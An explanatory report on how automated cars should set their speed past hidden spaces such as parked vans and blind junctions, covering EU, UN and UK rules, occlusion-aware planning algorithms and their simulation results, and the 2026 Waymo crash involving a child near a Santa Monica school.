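Graubohm and colleagues object that this can be physically impossible, and the regulation's own figures support them. For another scenario, the regulation assumes that a vehicle starts to brake after 0.1 seconds and, 0.3 seconds later, reaches its full braking of 6 m/s². Braking this way, a car needs almost 1.2 seconds to lose 20 km/h. Someone who steps out 1 metre from the car's path at 5 km/h reaches it in 0.72 seconds, by which time the car has lost only about 10 km/h. To meet the requirement every time, the car would have to keep at least 1.6 metres from the parked vehicle or drive slowly enough to stop in time.

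The regulation also does not specify the starting speed for measuring the 20 km/h reduction. If it is the car's speed when the person appears, a car that brakes from 45 to 25 km/h passes, while one that had already slowed to 25 km/h and brakes to 10 km/h fails, even though it would do far less harm. Measuring from the car's normal speed on that street would reward the caution that the regulation calls for elsewhere.

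Safety groups criticised the assumed walking and cycling speeds while the regulation was still in draft. ETSC's *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities*, which the European Transport Safety Council wrote with cycling and pedestrian federations, argued that 5 km/h for walking and 15 km/h for cycling are only average speeds, so a vehicle designed to them would have to protect only about half of people walking or cycling normally. A leisurely jogger moves at more than 6.5 km/h, and a Dutch study found that cyclists in towns average 17.3 km/h, or 26.9 km/h on fast electric bikes. The groups asked for values that cover 95% of people, and for tests of whether a vehicle anticipates danger. The final regulation kept 5 and 15 km/h.

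Manufacturers may use other values if they document their assumptions, show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk and support this with data from vehicles in service. They also set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A footnote gives one death per ten million hours of operation as a guide.

### What is in force in December 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation but kept the 20 km/h requirement. The amendment, in force since 24 March 2026 according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), mainly concerns automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. Manufacturers may now sell unlimited numbers of cars with this feature, but other fully automated vehicles are still limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type.

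The European Commission chose a stricter rule for valet parking. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and it must avoid every collision with anyone who crosses or stands in its path, hidden or not. Tests include moving objects that start out of view and a small object placed just past a bend or at the foot of a ramp. Full avoidance is more realistic in a car park, where driving very slowly delays few people. But the manufacturer specifies the smallest person the car must detect and the distance it must keep, so the rule still depends partly on the manufacturer's assumptions.

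UNECE's vehicle forum approved the United Nations regulation on automated driving in June, but it is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. A parallel global technical regulation covers countries that use a different UN agreement. It takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

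The UN regulation's standard is a competent and careful human driver, but how manufacturers should show that a system meets it is still under discussion. A British proposal from May, listed in the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, would have them explain how they apply the standard. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or check it against a list of behaviours. The UN working party was still revising its guidance in September, according to the site.

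Britain has not yet settled the detailed rules under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten safety principles for judging whether vehicles meet that standard, including predicting hazards and taking particular care around children. None of the principles sets a speed for a blind corner. The consultation closed on 9 September. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the whole system is expected to be in place in the second half of 2027. Parliament is due to vote on the principles that year, according to the UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

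The older traffic laws still matter under these new rules. The European Union requires automated vehicles to obey the traffic rules of the country they are driving in, and the first of Britain's draft principles covers traffic law and the Highway Code. An automated car in Germany must therefore be able to stop within the visible distance and rule out danger to children, as well as meet the 20 km/h requirement. Developers therefore also face the unsettled question of the parked vans.

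### How much risk should remain?

The strictest view is that an automated car should avoid every foreseeable collision. The chipmaker Nvidia's Safety Force Field, a 2019 framework, takes this approach: the car assumes that someone is in every hidden space and adjusts its speed and clearance accordingly. Nvidia's engineers did not publish their assumptions about how those people move. ETSC and its partners argue that a system is not ready for public streets if it fails to avoid people moving at realistic speeds when doing so is physically possible. Those who bring a new danger to the street would then be responsible for preventing it. It is hard to decide what counts as foreseeable. A running child certainly does, and allowing for that alone can slow a car almost to a halt on a narrow street with parked vans.

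The UK government prefers that automated cars match a careful human driver, and considers it unrealistic to expect no collisions. It argues that this standard is higher than average driving, because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. It says a stricter standard would have no agreed definition and could delay vehicles that might save lives. One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that overcautious automated cars could provoke aggressive driving around them. In a previous consultation, 56% of respondents supported the careful-driver standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

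Prospective passengers may want a vehicle that is safer than a competent and careful driver. In a British survey reported in DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% of respondents would use a vehicle as safe as such a driver, 56.5% one slightly safer, and about three-quarters one much safer. The survey asked about riding in the vehicle, and people crossing the street in front of it might answer differently.

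The careful-driver standard could mean two things at a blind corner. If a car reacts faster than a human driver, it can stop within the same distance from a higher speed. A standard based on outcomes would therefore let it drive faster than a careful human, as long as it was equally safe. A standard based on behaviour would require it to slow down as the human does, and its quicker reactions would add a margin of safety. The UK government chose to assess behaviour, partly because it will be some time before the few vehicles in service produce enough crash data to test a numerical target. This choice does not settle whether the model driver follows rule 126 to the letter or passes parked vans at the usual speed.

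Graubohm and colleagues argue that the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, because the choice is beyond developers' competence. People could agree to remove hiding places beside the road, or accept that some of these collisions will continue even when cars drive themselves. A single limit on deaths per hour would not be enough, because a car with an excellent record on main roads could meet it while driving too fast past a school. Britain's draft principles partly address this by requiring that automated vehicles do not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users.

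A public debate would need a clearer question than whether cars should drive carefully. *Public perceptions on safety automated vehicles* describes workshops for the British transport ministry in which participants could easily list careful behaviours and gave moderate support to the careful-driver standard, but often found it ambiguous. A more useful question might be how fast a car should pass a parked van on a street with a 30 km/h limit, given the delay at each speed and the number of people it would probably injure. The delay is easy to calculate, but estimating the injuries requires knowing how often people step out from hidden spaces on such streets.

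## How do planning programs turn hidden space into a driving speed?

An automated car has to choose a speed past every hidden space, though nobody has good figures for how often people step out of them. The car's planning program works out a path and speed for the next few seconds and updates them several times a second. The two main kinds of planning program both test the car's plan against phantom road users, which are hypothetical people or vehicles placed in unobserved space. One kind plans for every road user who could possibly be there, however unlikely, while the other estimates how likely and how dangerous the possibilities are and slows the car to match.

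### Planning for everyone who could be there

A program that allows for every possibility can come with a guarantee that, under stated assumptions, the car will not hit anyone who emerges. Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, showed how to do this for vehicles at junctions. Their program repeats five steps every tenth of a second:

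1. It uses the sensor data and a detailed map to find every place where the edge of the visible area cuts across a lane.
2. It discards the edges that pose no danger, such as those on lanes that never meet the car's route, lanes that lead away from the car and lanes whose traffic has to give way.
3. It places one phantom vehicle at each remaining edge, with a speed anywhere between zero and 10% above the limit.
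4. It calculates the phantom vehicle's reachable set, meaning all the positions that the vehicle could occupy at each moment over the next 2.25 seconds if it kept to its lane and accelerated or braked at up to 10 m/s².
5. It checks whether the car's plan would put the car in any of those positions at the same moment.

One phantom vehicle per edge is enough, because any vehicle further back must pass the edge to reach the car, so the phantom vehicle's reachable set already covers it. The sets grow quickly. On a road with a limit of 14 m/s (50 km/h), a phantom vehicle travelling 10% over the limit covers 35 metres in 2.25 seconds, so the program treats all 35 metres as possibly occupied by then.

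Each plan is an intended movement lasting a tenth of a second, followed by braking to a safe state. The program adopts a plan only if both parts stay clear of every reachable set. If it finds no such plan, the car carries out the braking part of the previous plan, which has already passed the check. As long as the car starts in a safe state, it always has a checked braking maneuver available.

The braking rate in this plan affects how cautiously the car drives. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s², which stops a car from 9 m/s (32 km/h) in 2.25 seconds. Gentler braking would be more comfortable but take longer, giving the reachable sets more time to grow and block more plans. Stopping is also not always safe, since a car that halts halfway across another lane blocks traffic there. For merging and crossing, the program has to find a long enough gap instead.

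The method was tested on three simulated junctions modelled on real ones in Germany. At a T-junction, a large container hid one arm of the main road until the car was about 2 metres from joining it. A program that checked only visible vehicles kept the car at the same speed for 2.1 seconds, then detected an oncoming car and braked as hard as it could. That was too late to avoid a collision if the other driver was speeding by 10% and did not react. When the program also accounted for phantom vehicles, the car slowed down beforehand and stopped to give way. If the road had been empty, the car could have joined after slowing to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h).

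### Remembering which space was empty

In another of these simulations, a passing vehicle blocked the car's view of a lane that had been partly visible a moment before. The program kept no record of what the sensors had observed, so it allowed for a vehicle anywhere in the lane and slowed the car more than necessary.

Suppose the sensors see 40 metres of empty side road just before a bus blocks the view, and traffic there moves at no more than 10 m/s. One second later, no hidden vehicle can be nearer than 30 metres, and after two seconds none can be nearer than 20. After four seconds, a vehicle could be right behind the bus, so the earlier observation no longer helps. A program that kept no record of the observation would have to assume this from the start.

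*Foresee the Unseen* (2022), by Sánchez, Nyberg and colleagues, uses this kind of reasoning to track where hidden road users could still be. Later work by Nyberg also narrows down how fast they could be going. For example, a car that has stayed hidden behind a moving lorry for several seconds must have been travelling at roughly the lorry's speed.

A planning program can rule out more hidden road users if it keeps a longer record of what its sensors saw, but how many more depends on the street. Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026), in *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, measured this in eight traffic scenes recorded by vehicles of the driverless-taxi company Waymo. For each scene they generated several thousand possible positions of hidden vehicles and pedestrians, then deleted those that a road user could have reached only by crossing space the sensors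 had observed to be empty. Extending the record from one frame of sensor data to 20, about two seconds, removed 18% of the possibilities on average, with a range from under 5% to 35%. The reduction was large where the car's own movement revealed the hidden lanes and small where something blocked the view throughout, as a building at a corner does for most of the approach.

### Slowing early or braking late

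Orzechowski and colleagues found that the car switched to its emergency braking plan at all three junctions they tested, even when nobody was coming. The program planned a normal approach, and the safety check overrode it at the last moment.

A check of this kind is a safety filter. Engineers can add one to almost any planning program, but the ride may be rough if the program does not take the filter into account. Nyberg and colleagues demonstrated this in their crest simulation. The car approaches at 14 m/s with a target speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h), and the length of road in view falls from 50 to 15 metres. They ran three versions of the program, each with and without a stationary car beyond the crest:

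- *No allowance for hidden vehicles.* The car stayed close to its target speed and could not stop for the stationary car.
- *A safety filter added.* The car drove normally for the first two seconds, then braked as in an emergency whether or not there was anything beyond the crest. It stopped just in time for the stationary car. On the empty road, it accelerated hard afterwards until the filter intervened again.
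- *Contingency planning.* The car slowed down early and smoothly, the filter did not have to intervene, and the car still stopped in time.

The stopping formula explains the first result. In the simulation the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needs 25.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If the stationary car comes into view only 15 metres ahead, the automated car hits it at about 37 km/h. To stop within 15 metres, it can travel at no more than 11.3 m/s, or 41 km/h. With a delay of 1 second, the limit would be only 30 km/h. Contingency planning slows the car smoothly to a safe speed before the visible distance shortens, but it does not raise the limit.

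The program chooses a driving speed by building a tree of possible plans. From the car's current state, it tries 128 changes of speed, then extends the most promising ones second by second to cover the next five seconds. It keeps a branch only if the branch passes two tests. The car must avoid collisions in the expected case, where visible vehicles keep their speed and nobody emerges from hidden space. At the end of each segment, the car must also still be able to brake to a stop without touching any reachable set.

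The program calculates how much road the car will have in view at each point along a branch, so a fast approach to the crest fails the second test several seconds before the car gets there. From the branches that pass, the program picks the one with the smoothest movement and the smallest departure from the target speed, which favors easing off early over braking hard at the top. If no branch passes, the car uses the last braking plan that did.

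### What the guarantee depends on

Nyberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the car detects everything in view without fault and that hidden road users obey the traffic rules. In their crest simulation, other vehicles travel in the same direction as the car at up to 20 m/s, so the guarantee does not cover an oncoming driver who comes over the crest in the wrong lane while overtaking. Orzechowski and colleagues leave out lanes whose traffic has to give way, so they do not account for drivers who ignore a give-way sign.

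Engineers could relax these conditions, but the car would have to drive more slowly. Nyberg and colleagues suggest allowing for detection errors by treating a margin at the edge of the visible area as hidden too. A program could also assume that phantom road users move faster. In one simulation in *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, the program assumed that a hidden vehicle would travel at no more than 4.44 m/s (16 km/h), and the vehicle that emerged was travelling at 4.2 m/s. The car slowed and let it pass, but the result is weak evidence that the program would work on streets where people drive at 30 km/h.

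The program also needs an accurate model of the car. Wang and colleagues tested a worst-case planner, which allows for the fastest pedestrian it considers possible, in a simulation where pedestrians walked out from behind a parked truck. The planner collided in 3, 5 and 9 of 50 runs in three settings. They attributed some of the collisions to its imperfect model of how the simulated car responds to the controls. Even if the program reasoned correctly about hidden pedestrians, the car could still hit them because it did not slow down as calculated.

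Avoiding every position a hidden road user could reach may be stricter than necessary, since the car will see that road user emerge and can react. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) therefore treats the encounter as a game against a hidden opponent who is trying to cause a collision, and takes the car's later reactions into account. According to Zheng, Yang and colleagues in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), this approach handles only one opponent at a time, a serious limitation at a busy junction.

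### Scoring phantom road users

Programs of the other type give each phantom road user a weight. In *Occlusion-Aware Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments*, Yu, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson scattered many phantom vehicles over the hidden parts of lanes, each with a random position and a random constant speed. The program assigned a higher risk to points on the car's route that more phantoms could reach, then looked for a path and speed with a low total risk.

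*Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the scattered vehicles with a formula. For each hidden stretch of lane, the researchers assume a vehicle is equally likely to be anywhere on it and to have any speed from zero to a maximum. The formula gives the share of these combinations of position and speed that would bring the vehicle to a given point within a few seconds.

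Suppose a hidden stretch of lane is 6 metres long and ends 2 metres before the point where the lanes cross, and a vehicle in it can travel at up to 10 m/s. To reach the crossing point within 4 seconds, a vehicle at the near end of the stretch needs a speed of at least 0.5 m/s, and one at the far end needs at least 2 m/s. About 88% of the possible combinations of starting position and speed would get a vehicle there in time. For a point 30 metres beyond the crossing, the share is about 13%. The program multiplies this share by the length of the hidden stretch, since a longer stretch is more likely to contain a vehicle, and reduces the result towards the sides of the lane, where vehicles seldom drive.

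The program adds up the scores along the car's route and turns the total, *r*, into a speed limit. Below a lower threshold *r*₁ the score does not slow the car. Between that and an upper threshold *r*₂, the limit is

*H* − (*H* − *L*) × (*r* − *r*₁) / (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

where *H* is the highest speed allowed near hidden space and *L* is the lowest. Above *r*₂ the limit stays at *L*. Because *L* is greater than zero, the car keeps moving however high the risk score is. Park and colleagues chose this deliberately, to match expert drivers, who sometimes accept a risk in order to get through.

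The formula is also faster, taking 1 to 3 milliseconds per calculation compared with 19 to 40 milliseconds for the scattered-vehicle method. This matters when the program has to repeat the calculation many times a second.

Neither score gives much weight to harm. A phantom lorry counts the same as a phantom moped, and how hard the car would hit someone makes no difference. *From Shadows to Safety* (2025), by Moller, Schwarzmeier and Betz, links the two families by combining a record of hidden areas over time with measures to reduce risk.

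Park and colleagues compared their speed limit with a program that ignored hidden road users and with a worst-case program that avoided every position a phantom road user could reach. They ran five scenes 500 times each in CARLA, a driving simulator. The table shows how often the car collided, how long it took to get through, and how often the worst-case car froze, meaning it stopped and never went on.

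| Scene | No allowance | Speed limit from risk score | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (with a turn) | 15.8%, 14.2 s | 6.0%, 20.6 s | 0%, 31.5 s, froze in 70% of runs |
| 2 (with a turn) | 0.6%, 15.0 s | 0.2%, 16.8 s | 0%, 27.3 s, froze in 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.6%, 8.8 s | 1.4%, 13.0 s | 0%, 21.6 s |
| 4 | 1.2%, 11.1 s | 0.4%, 17.4 s | 0%, 27.6 s |
| 5 (hidden pedestrian) | 24.0%, 12.6 s | 10.0%, 13.8 s | 0%, 30.3 s, froze in 97.8% |

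The collision rates are so high because every run had a hidden road user on the way and many of the vehicles were speeding, so they do not mean that a car would hit a pedestrian at one in ten blind corners. The worst-case program's lack of collisions also needs careful interpretation, because a frozen car does not hit anyone. In the pedestrian runs, the speed limit delayed the car by only 1.2 seconds, but the car still had a collision in one run out of ten. A lower *L* would probably have prevented some of these collisions but delayed the car more.

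### Setting a tolerated risk

A risk score has no natural unit, so designers have to tune the thresholds that turn it into a speed. Wang and colleagues use a probability instead. The designer sets a tolerated risk of collision, say 10%, and the program limits the car's acceleration so that the estimated risk stays below it.

The risk estimate comes from many 10-second simulations for each combination of the car's position and speed. In each one, pedestrians appeared from behind the truck at random times, and the car braked when one came into view. The share of runs without a collision was the estimated probability of safety. The program looks up these results in a stored table while driving. If the risk is acceptable, the car drives normally. Otherwise it has to slow down or, if it is already too close to stop, accelerate to get clear.

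With a tolerated risk of 10%, the probabilistic controller was safe in 98% of 50 runs that started 180 metres away and took 27 seconds on average. A simple worst-case controller, which braked whenever it detected any risk, was safe in every run but took 55 seconds. In runs that started 60 metres away, the probabilistic controller was safe every time and took 11 seconds, compared with 23 for the worst-case controller. However, 50 runs are too few to verify a small risk, because even with no collisions the true collision rate could plausibly be as high as 6%.

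A tolerance of 10% is suitable for a laboratory comparison but far too high for a street. The same calculation would work with a much smaller figure, but the program would then need the probability of very rare events.

### Decision models with partial observation

Some researchers build uncertainty into the whole decision by modeling it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The program keeps a probability for each possible hidden situation and updates these probabilities as the sensors provide more information. It then chooses the action with the best expected outcome, weighing delay and discomfort against the risk of collision.

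Suppose the program starts with a 10% probability that a car is in the side street, and a car there would have had a 50% chance of coming into view during the last second. If nothing has appeared, the probability drops to about 5%. Such a program can also calculate that edging forward is worthwhile because it will improve the view, even if it gains little distance.

The main difficulty is the amount of calculation, because the number of possible situations and action sequences grows enormously. Practical programs simplify the problem or examine a random sample of possible futures, but Nyberg and colleagues point out that sampling handles rare events poorly. If someone steps out once in 10,000 passes, a sample of 1,000 futures will miss this event about nine times out of ten, and the program will then plan as if it could not happen. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic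 Active Perception* notes that planning with such models is less cautious than worst-case methods but does not guarantee safety.

The behaviour of other road users can also be evidence of hidden hazards. If a visible car brakes for no apparent reason, its driver may be reacting to something that the automated car cannot detect. *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a program that uses such behaviour to infer where other drivers are going and whether something is hidden from view. Its designers set the starting probability of a hidden vehicle low because a higher value could have made the car overly cautious.

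### Learning the risk from recorded traffic

Recorded traffic could replace some of these guesses, but dangerous encounters with hidden road users are rare in the recordings. In *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) added artificial encounters by placing phantom vehicles in the hidden lanes of scenes recorded by Waymo. A model trained on ordinary traffic generated realistic movements for these vehicles, and the researchers steered the model towards near misses and collisions with the automated car.

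They used these scenes to make maps, divided into half-metre squares, of where hidden traffic is likely to pass and where it could hit the car. They trained a neural network on 1,000 scenes to predict the risk from a street map and the area in view. The planning program multiplies the predicted risk by the square of the car's speed and tries to keep the result low. This makes some allowance for harm, because the energy of an impact also rises with the square of the speed.

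They tested the program on 100 other scenes. Their main measure was time to collision, the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. The lowest value in each scene averaged 7.7 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for a program that ignored hidden space and 4.4 seconds for Park and colleagues' speed limit. When they trained the network on the recordings alone, the average was 4.9 seconds, so most of the improvement came from the artificial encounters.

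The test has two weaknesses. The automated car followed a recorded path and changed only its speed, while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and did not react to it. None of the four measures was travel time, so the results do not show how much of the extra margin came from driving slowly. Park and colleagues' method did better on a score that combined risk and speed, with 0.30 against 0.68, where lower is safer.

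### When the probabilities are wrong

The probabilities in these methods come from different sources. Yu and colleagues and Park and colleagues lack better information, so they treat all positions and speeds as equally likely. A hidden farm track therefore gets the same score as a hidden main road of the same length. Wang and colleagues chose the times at which pedestrians appear and used the same pattern to calculate the risk and to test the car, so the program's probabilities were correct by design. Jia and colleagues learned from real traffic but deliberately made it more dangerous, so their map shows where an encounter could be serious, not how often one happens. None of them counted how often people emerge from hidden spaces at a particular kind of corner.

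Suppose a program is meant to limit collisions to one in a million passes of a gap between parked vans. It assumes that someone steps out once in 10,000 passes, so it chooses a speed at which the car would hit one in 100 of those people. If the gap is near a school and someone steps out once in 500 passes, the car will hit someone once in 50,000 passes, 20 times as often as intended. Nothing that the sensors detect on a normal pass would reveal the mistake. Where people step out less often than assumed, the car would drive too slowly for years without anyone being able to show that it was wrong.

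Worst-case programs avoid this error because they do not use frequencies. They still have to assume a maximum speed for a hidden person, and their guarantee does not cover anyone who moves faster, however often that happens. Choosing this maximum raises the same difficulty that the running child raised for the stopping rule.

### The car that never moves

Worst-case programs can also leave a car waiting for a phantom vehicle that never arrives or goes away, and greater accuracy does not solve this problem. Narksri (2022) calls it deadlock in *Occlusion-aware speed and road position planning for autonomous vehicles*, a doctoral thesis from Nagoya University in Japan. The word usually describes real vehicles that are all waiting for one another.

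This can happen on the narrow street with the house at the corner. Suppose the car has stopped with its front bumper level with the edge of the side street, which is 5 metres wide. Its roof sensor is 2 metres short of the corner and can see only about 2 metres into the side street. A car 4.5 metres long has to travel 9.5 metres to clear the junction, which takes about 3.1 seconds at a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s². In that time, a phantom vehicle at 30 km/h covers 26 metres. The program would need to see about 26 metres into the side street before letting the car go, but the view will not improve while the car stands still. The program also rules out edging forward, because the phantom vehicle could hit the front of the car.

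At a blind junction of two narrow roads, the baseline planner in Narksri's experiments stopped before the junction and stayed there. Human drivers get across such junctions partly because drivers on the other road can see them coming. Once the car's bumper extends slightly into the side street, any driver on that street can see it, even though the car's own sensor, 2 metres further back, still cannot see the driver.

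Narksri's program uses this difference. It calculates which areas the car's sensors can see and where a hidden driver could see the car from. It then simulates many phantom vehicles and lets those that could see the car react, for instance by slowing down. Narksri based their behaviour on 232 crossings of blind junctions by 18 drivers in a residential area, sorted into three typical speed patterns. With this program, the car crossed the narrow junction without getting stuck.

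The method gives up part of the guarantee so the car can move. It assumes the hidden driver will look ahead and react, much as the principle of trust lets human drivers rely on others. That is reasonable for most motorists on a residential street, but a child on a bicycle may not look or know what to do. The sample is also small, with eighteen drivers in one residential area.

Park and colleagues' minimum speed solves the same problem more bluntly. The car always continues, and the remaining collisions are the price.

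### Combining a bold plan with a cautious one

In a January 2026 journal article, Zheng and colleagues combine contingency planning with Park and colleagues' risk score. Every tenth of a second, their program calculates two plans for the next 4 seconds. The exploration plan tolerates a higher risk score, so the car keeps moving and improves its view. The fallback plan has a lower risk limit and slows the car sooner. Both plans begin with the same half-second of driving, so the car can switch between them without a jerk.

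In a simulation, the program crossed a junction with buildings at the corners and ten other vehicles in 12.5 seconds, never going slower than 1.6 m/s (about 6 km/h). Two existing planners took 16.4 and 17.9 seconds and nearly stopped on the way, and a version that ignored hidden space collided. The program took about 24 milliseconds for each calculation, which is fast enough for a moving car.

These results come from a single layout. The fallback plan limits the car's speed using a risk score that treats a hidden road user's possible positions and speeds as equally likely. This is less strict than the braking plan of Nyberg and colleagues, which has to avoid every position that a rule-abiding hidden road user could reach. The car could therefore follow its fallback plan and still be unable to stop for a road user who emerges at a bad moment.

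### What simulated streets can show

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulation. Park and colleagues drove a converted minibus through two of their scenes and found that it slowed down earlier than expert drivers, which made the ride more comfortable but took more time. Narksri recorded sensor data with a real car at two junctions and used them in simulations. The project page for *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* describes a test in which a one-tenth-scale robot car crossed a junction with three other moving vehicles without a collision.

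Simulation is good for comparing programs because each can face the same hidden road user at the same moment. One avoidable collision in simulation is also enough to prove that a program is unsafe. Simulation cannot give a collision rate for real streets, because researchers decide how often someone emerges, how fast they move and how well the sensors work.

A comparison can mislead if it covers few situations. Wang and colleagues included a simple controller that held a steady speed and ignored hidden pedestrians. In one setting it had no collisions in 50 runs because of when it happened to arrive, but in another it collided in about a quarter of runs. Testing only the first setting would have made ignoring hidden pedestrians look safe.

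Tan and colleagues' program searches the possible hidden vehicles that are consistent with what the sensors have observed for one that could move legally and collide with the automated car if it followed its plan. It then works out the car's best response and selects the hidden vehicle that leaves the car worst off despite that response. This separates collisions that the car could easily avoid by changing its plan from those it could not.

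In six of the eight Waymo scenes, the search found a hidden vehicle that would have hit the car if the car had kept to its plan. The car could avoid all six by giving up some progress and comfort, and its best responses scored between 85 and 96 on a scale where the original plan scores 100. The search found no such vehicle in the other two scenes, but it tried only a limited number of movements, so one could still exist.

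## What has happened on public roads, and would a human have done better?

Some reports of crashes on public roads give the speed at which an automated car approached a hidden road user. In the best-documented case so far, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old girl beside a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026.

### The crash in Santa Monica

Two US agencies are investigating. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for causes and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and oversees recalls.

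NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account released on 3 March, describes the sequence of events. At about 8:30 in the morning, the taxi had just let a passenger out in front of the school. It turned left, empty, into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph (27 km/h). Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car, walked to the front of it and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead, a large SUV that stood between her and the approaching taxi. The taxi braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

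The morning was clear and the road was dry, leaving occlusion as almost the only difficulty. The girl came from the taxi's left, so she had crossed almost the whole width of its front when it hit her.

The speed limit at that point was 25 mph (40 km/h). A school zone with a 15 mph (24 km/h) limit had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier, and the taxi had left it roughly two seconds before the impact. The NTSB has not said how fast the taxi was going in the school zone.

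NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), describes a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NTSB instead describes a queue, and its account is probably more reliable on this detail because it had video from the school and the taxi. Police said that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may affect who was at fault, but it has little bearing on how fast a car should pass a school at drop-off time, when children can be expected to cross this way.

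### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). Close to that speed, at 24 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's injury curve gives an adult a 10% risk of serious injury, and a child may be more vulnerable.

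Waymo calls its model driver NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Reaction-time experiments usually have a clear starting signal, such as a tone or a brake light, but a real traffic conflict often has none. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) measures the model driver's response time from the moment of surprise, when events contradict what the driver expected. The faster the surprise builds up, the sooner the model driver responds.

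*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo's engineers fitted a straight line to the response times of human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. The line gives a shorter response time when the conflict builds up more quickly, so a child who appears suddenly from behind an SUV should produce one of the model's shorter response times. The model driver then brakes with steadily increasing force up to a maximum, and can also swerve, according to *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models.

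This benchmark is demanding in one respect, because the model driver is never tired, drunk or distracted. Kusano et al. (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, point out that no real driver can achieve this, since everyone looks away from the road at times. The engineers can also make the benchmark stricter or more lenient by moving the line down or up, much like choosing a faster or slower group of drivers. Waymo's statement on the crash does not give the setting used for the 14 mph figure.

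The statement does not give the model driver's approach speed either. The phrase "in this same situation" suggests 17 mph, the taxi's own speed, as does the model's purpose. *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, a study that uses the model, distinguishes between avoiding a conflict and responding to one. NIEON covers only the response, so it can estimate how quickly an attentive driver would have braked for the girl, but not how fast that driver would have passed the queue.

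Waymo's earlier work shows how much it can matter to prevent conflicts from developing. Its engineers simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with Waymo's system in place of one of the drivers. The system prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early for a car that was about to turn. When a conflict did develop, the system avoided 75% of the collisions and the model driver 62.5%. The Santa Monica comparison covers only performance after a conflict has developed.

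### Was 17 mph too fast?

NHTSA is examining whether the taxi exercised appropriate caution, given the young pedestrians near a school at drop-off time. The agency will also examine how the system is meant to behave in and around school zones, whether it keeps to the speed limits there, and what it did after the impact. Even if the taxi reacted faster than any human would have, it could still have been going too fast beforehand.

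Neither agency has published the distance at which the girl came into view, but the two speeds Waymo gives allow a rough estimate. If the taxi responded in 0.5 seconds and braked at 6.5 m/s², it would have covered 3.8 metres before the brakes acted and 3.9 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, so the girl would have been 7.7 metres from the point of impact when she appeared. From 15 mph, with the same response time and braking, the taxi would have stopped in 6.8 metres, about 0.9 metres short of her.

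This calculation uses assumed values and does not reconstruct the crash. Other values change the margin, but a car that hits someone at 6 mph after braking from 17 mph would still have stopped from 15 mph, as long as the response time, braking rate and distance to the person are the same in both cases. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph takes one proportional to 15² = 225.

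By the same method, a model driver who would hit the girl at 14 mph has a response time of about 0.8 seconds, assuming equal braking over 7.7 metres. The table gives the impact speed for both response times at several approach speeds. The 17 mph row matches Waymo's figures because the estimate started from them.

| Approach speed | Impact speed, 0.5 s response | Impact speed, 0.8 s response |
|---|---|---|
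| 13 mph (21 km/h) | stops in time | stops in time |
| 15 mph (24 km/h) | stops in time | 9 mph |
| 17 mph (27 km/h) | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 14 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 22 mph | 25 mph |

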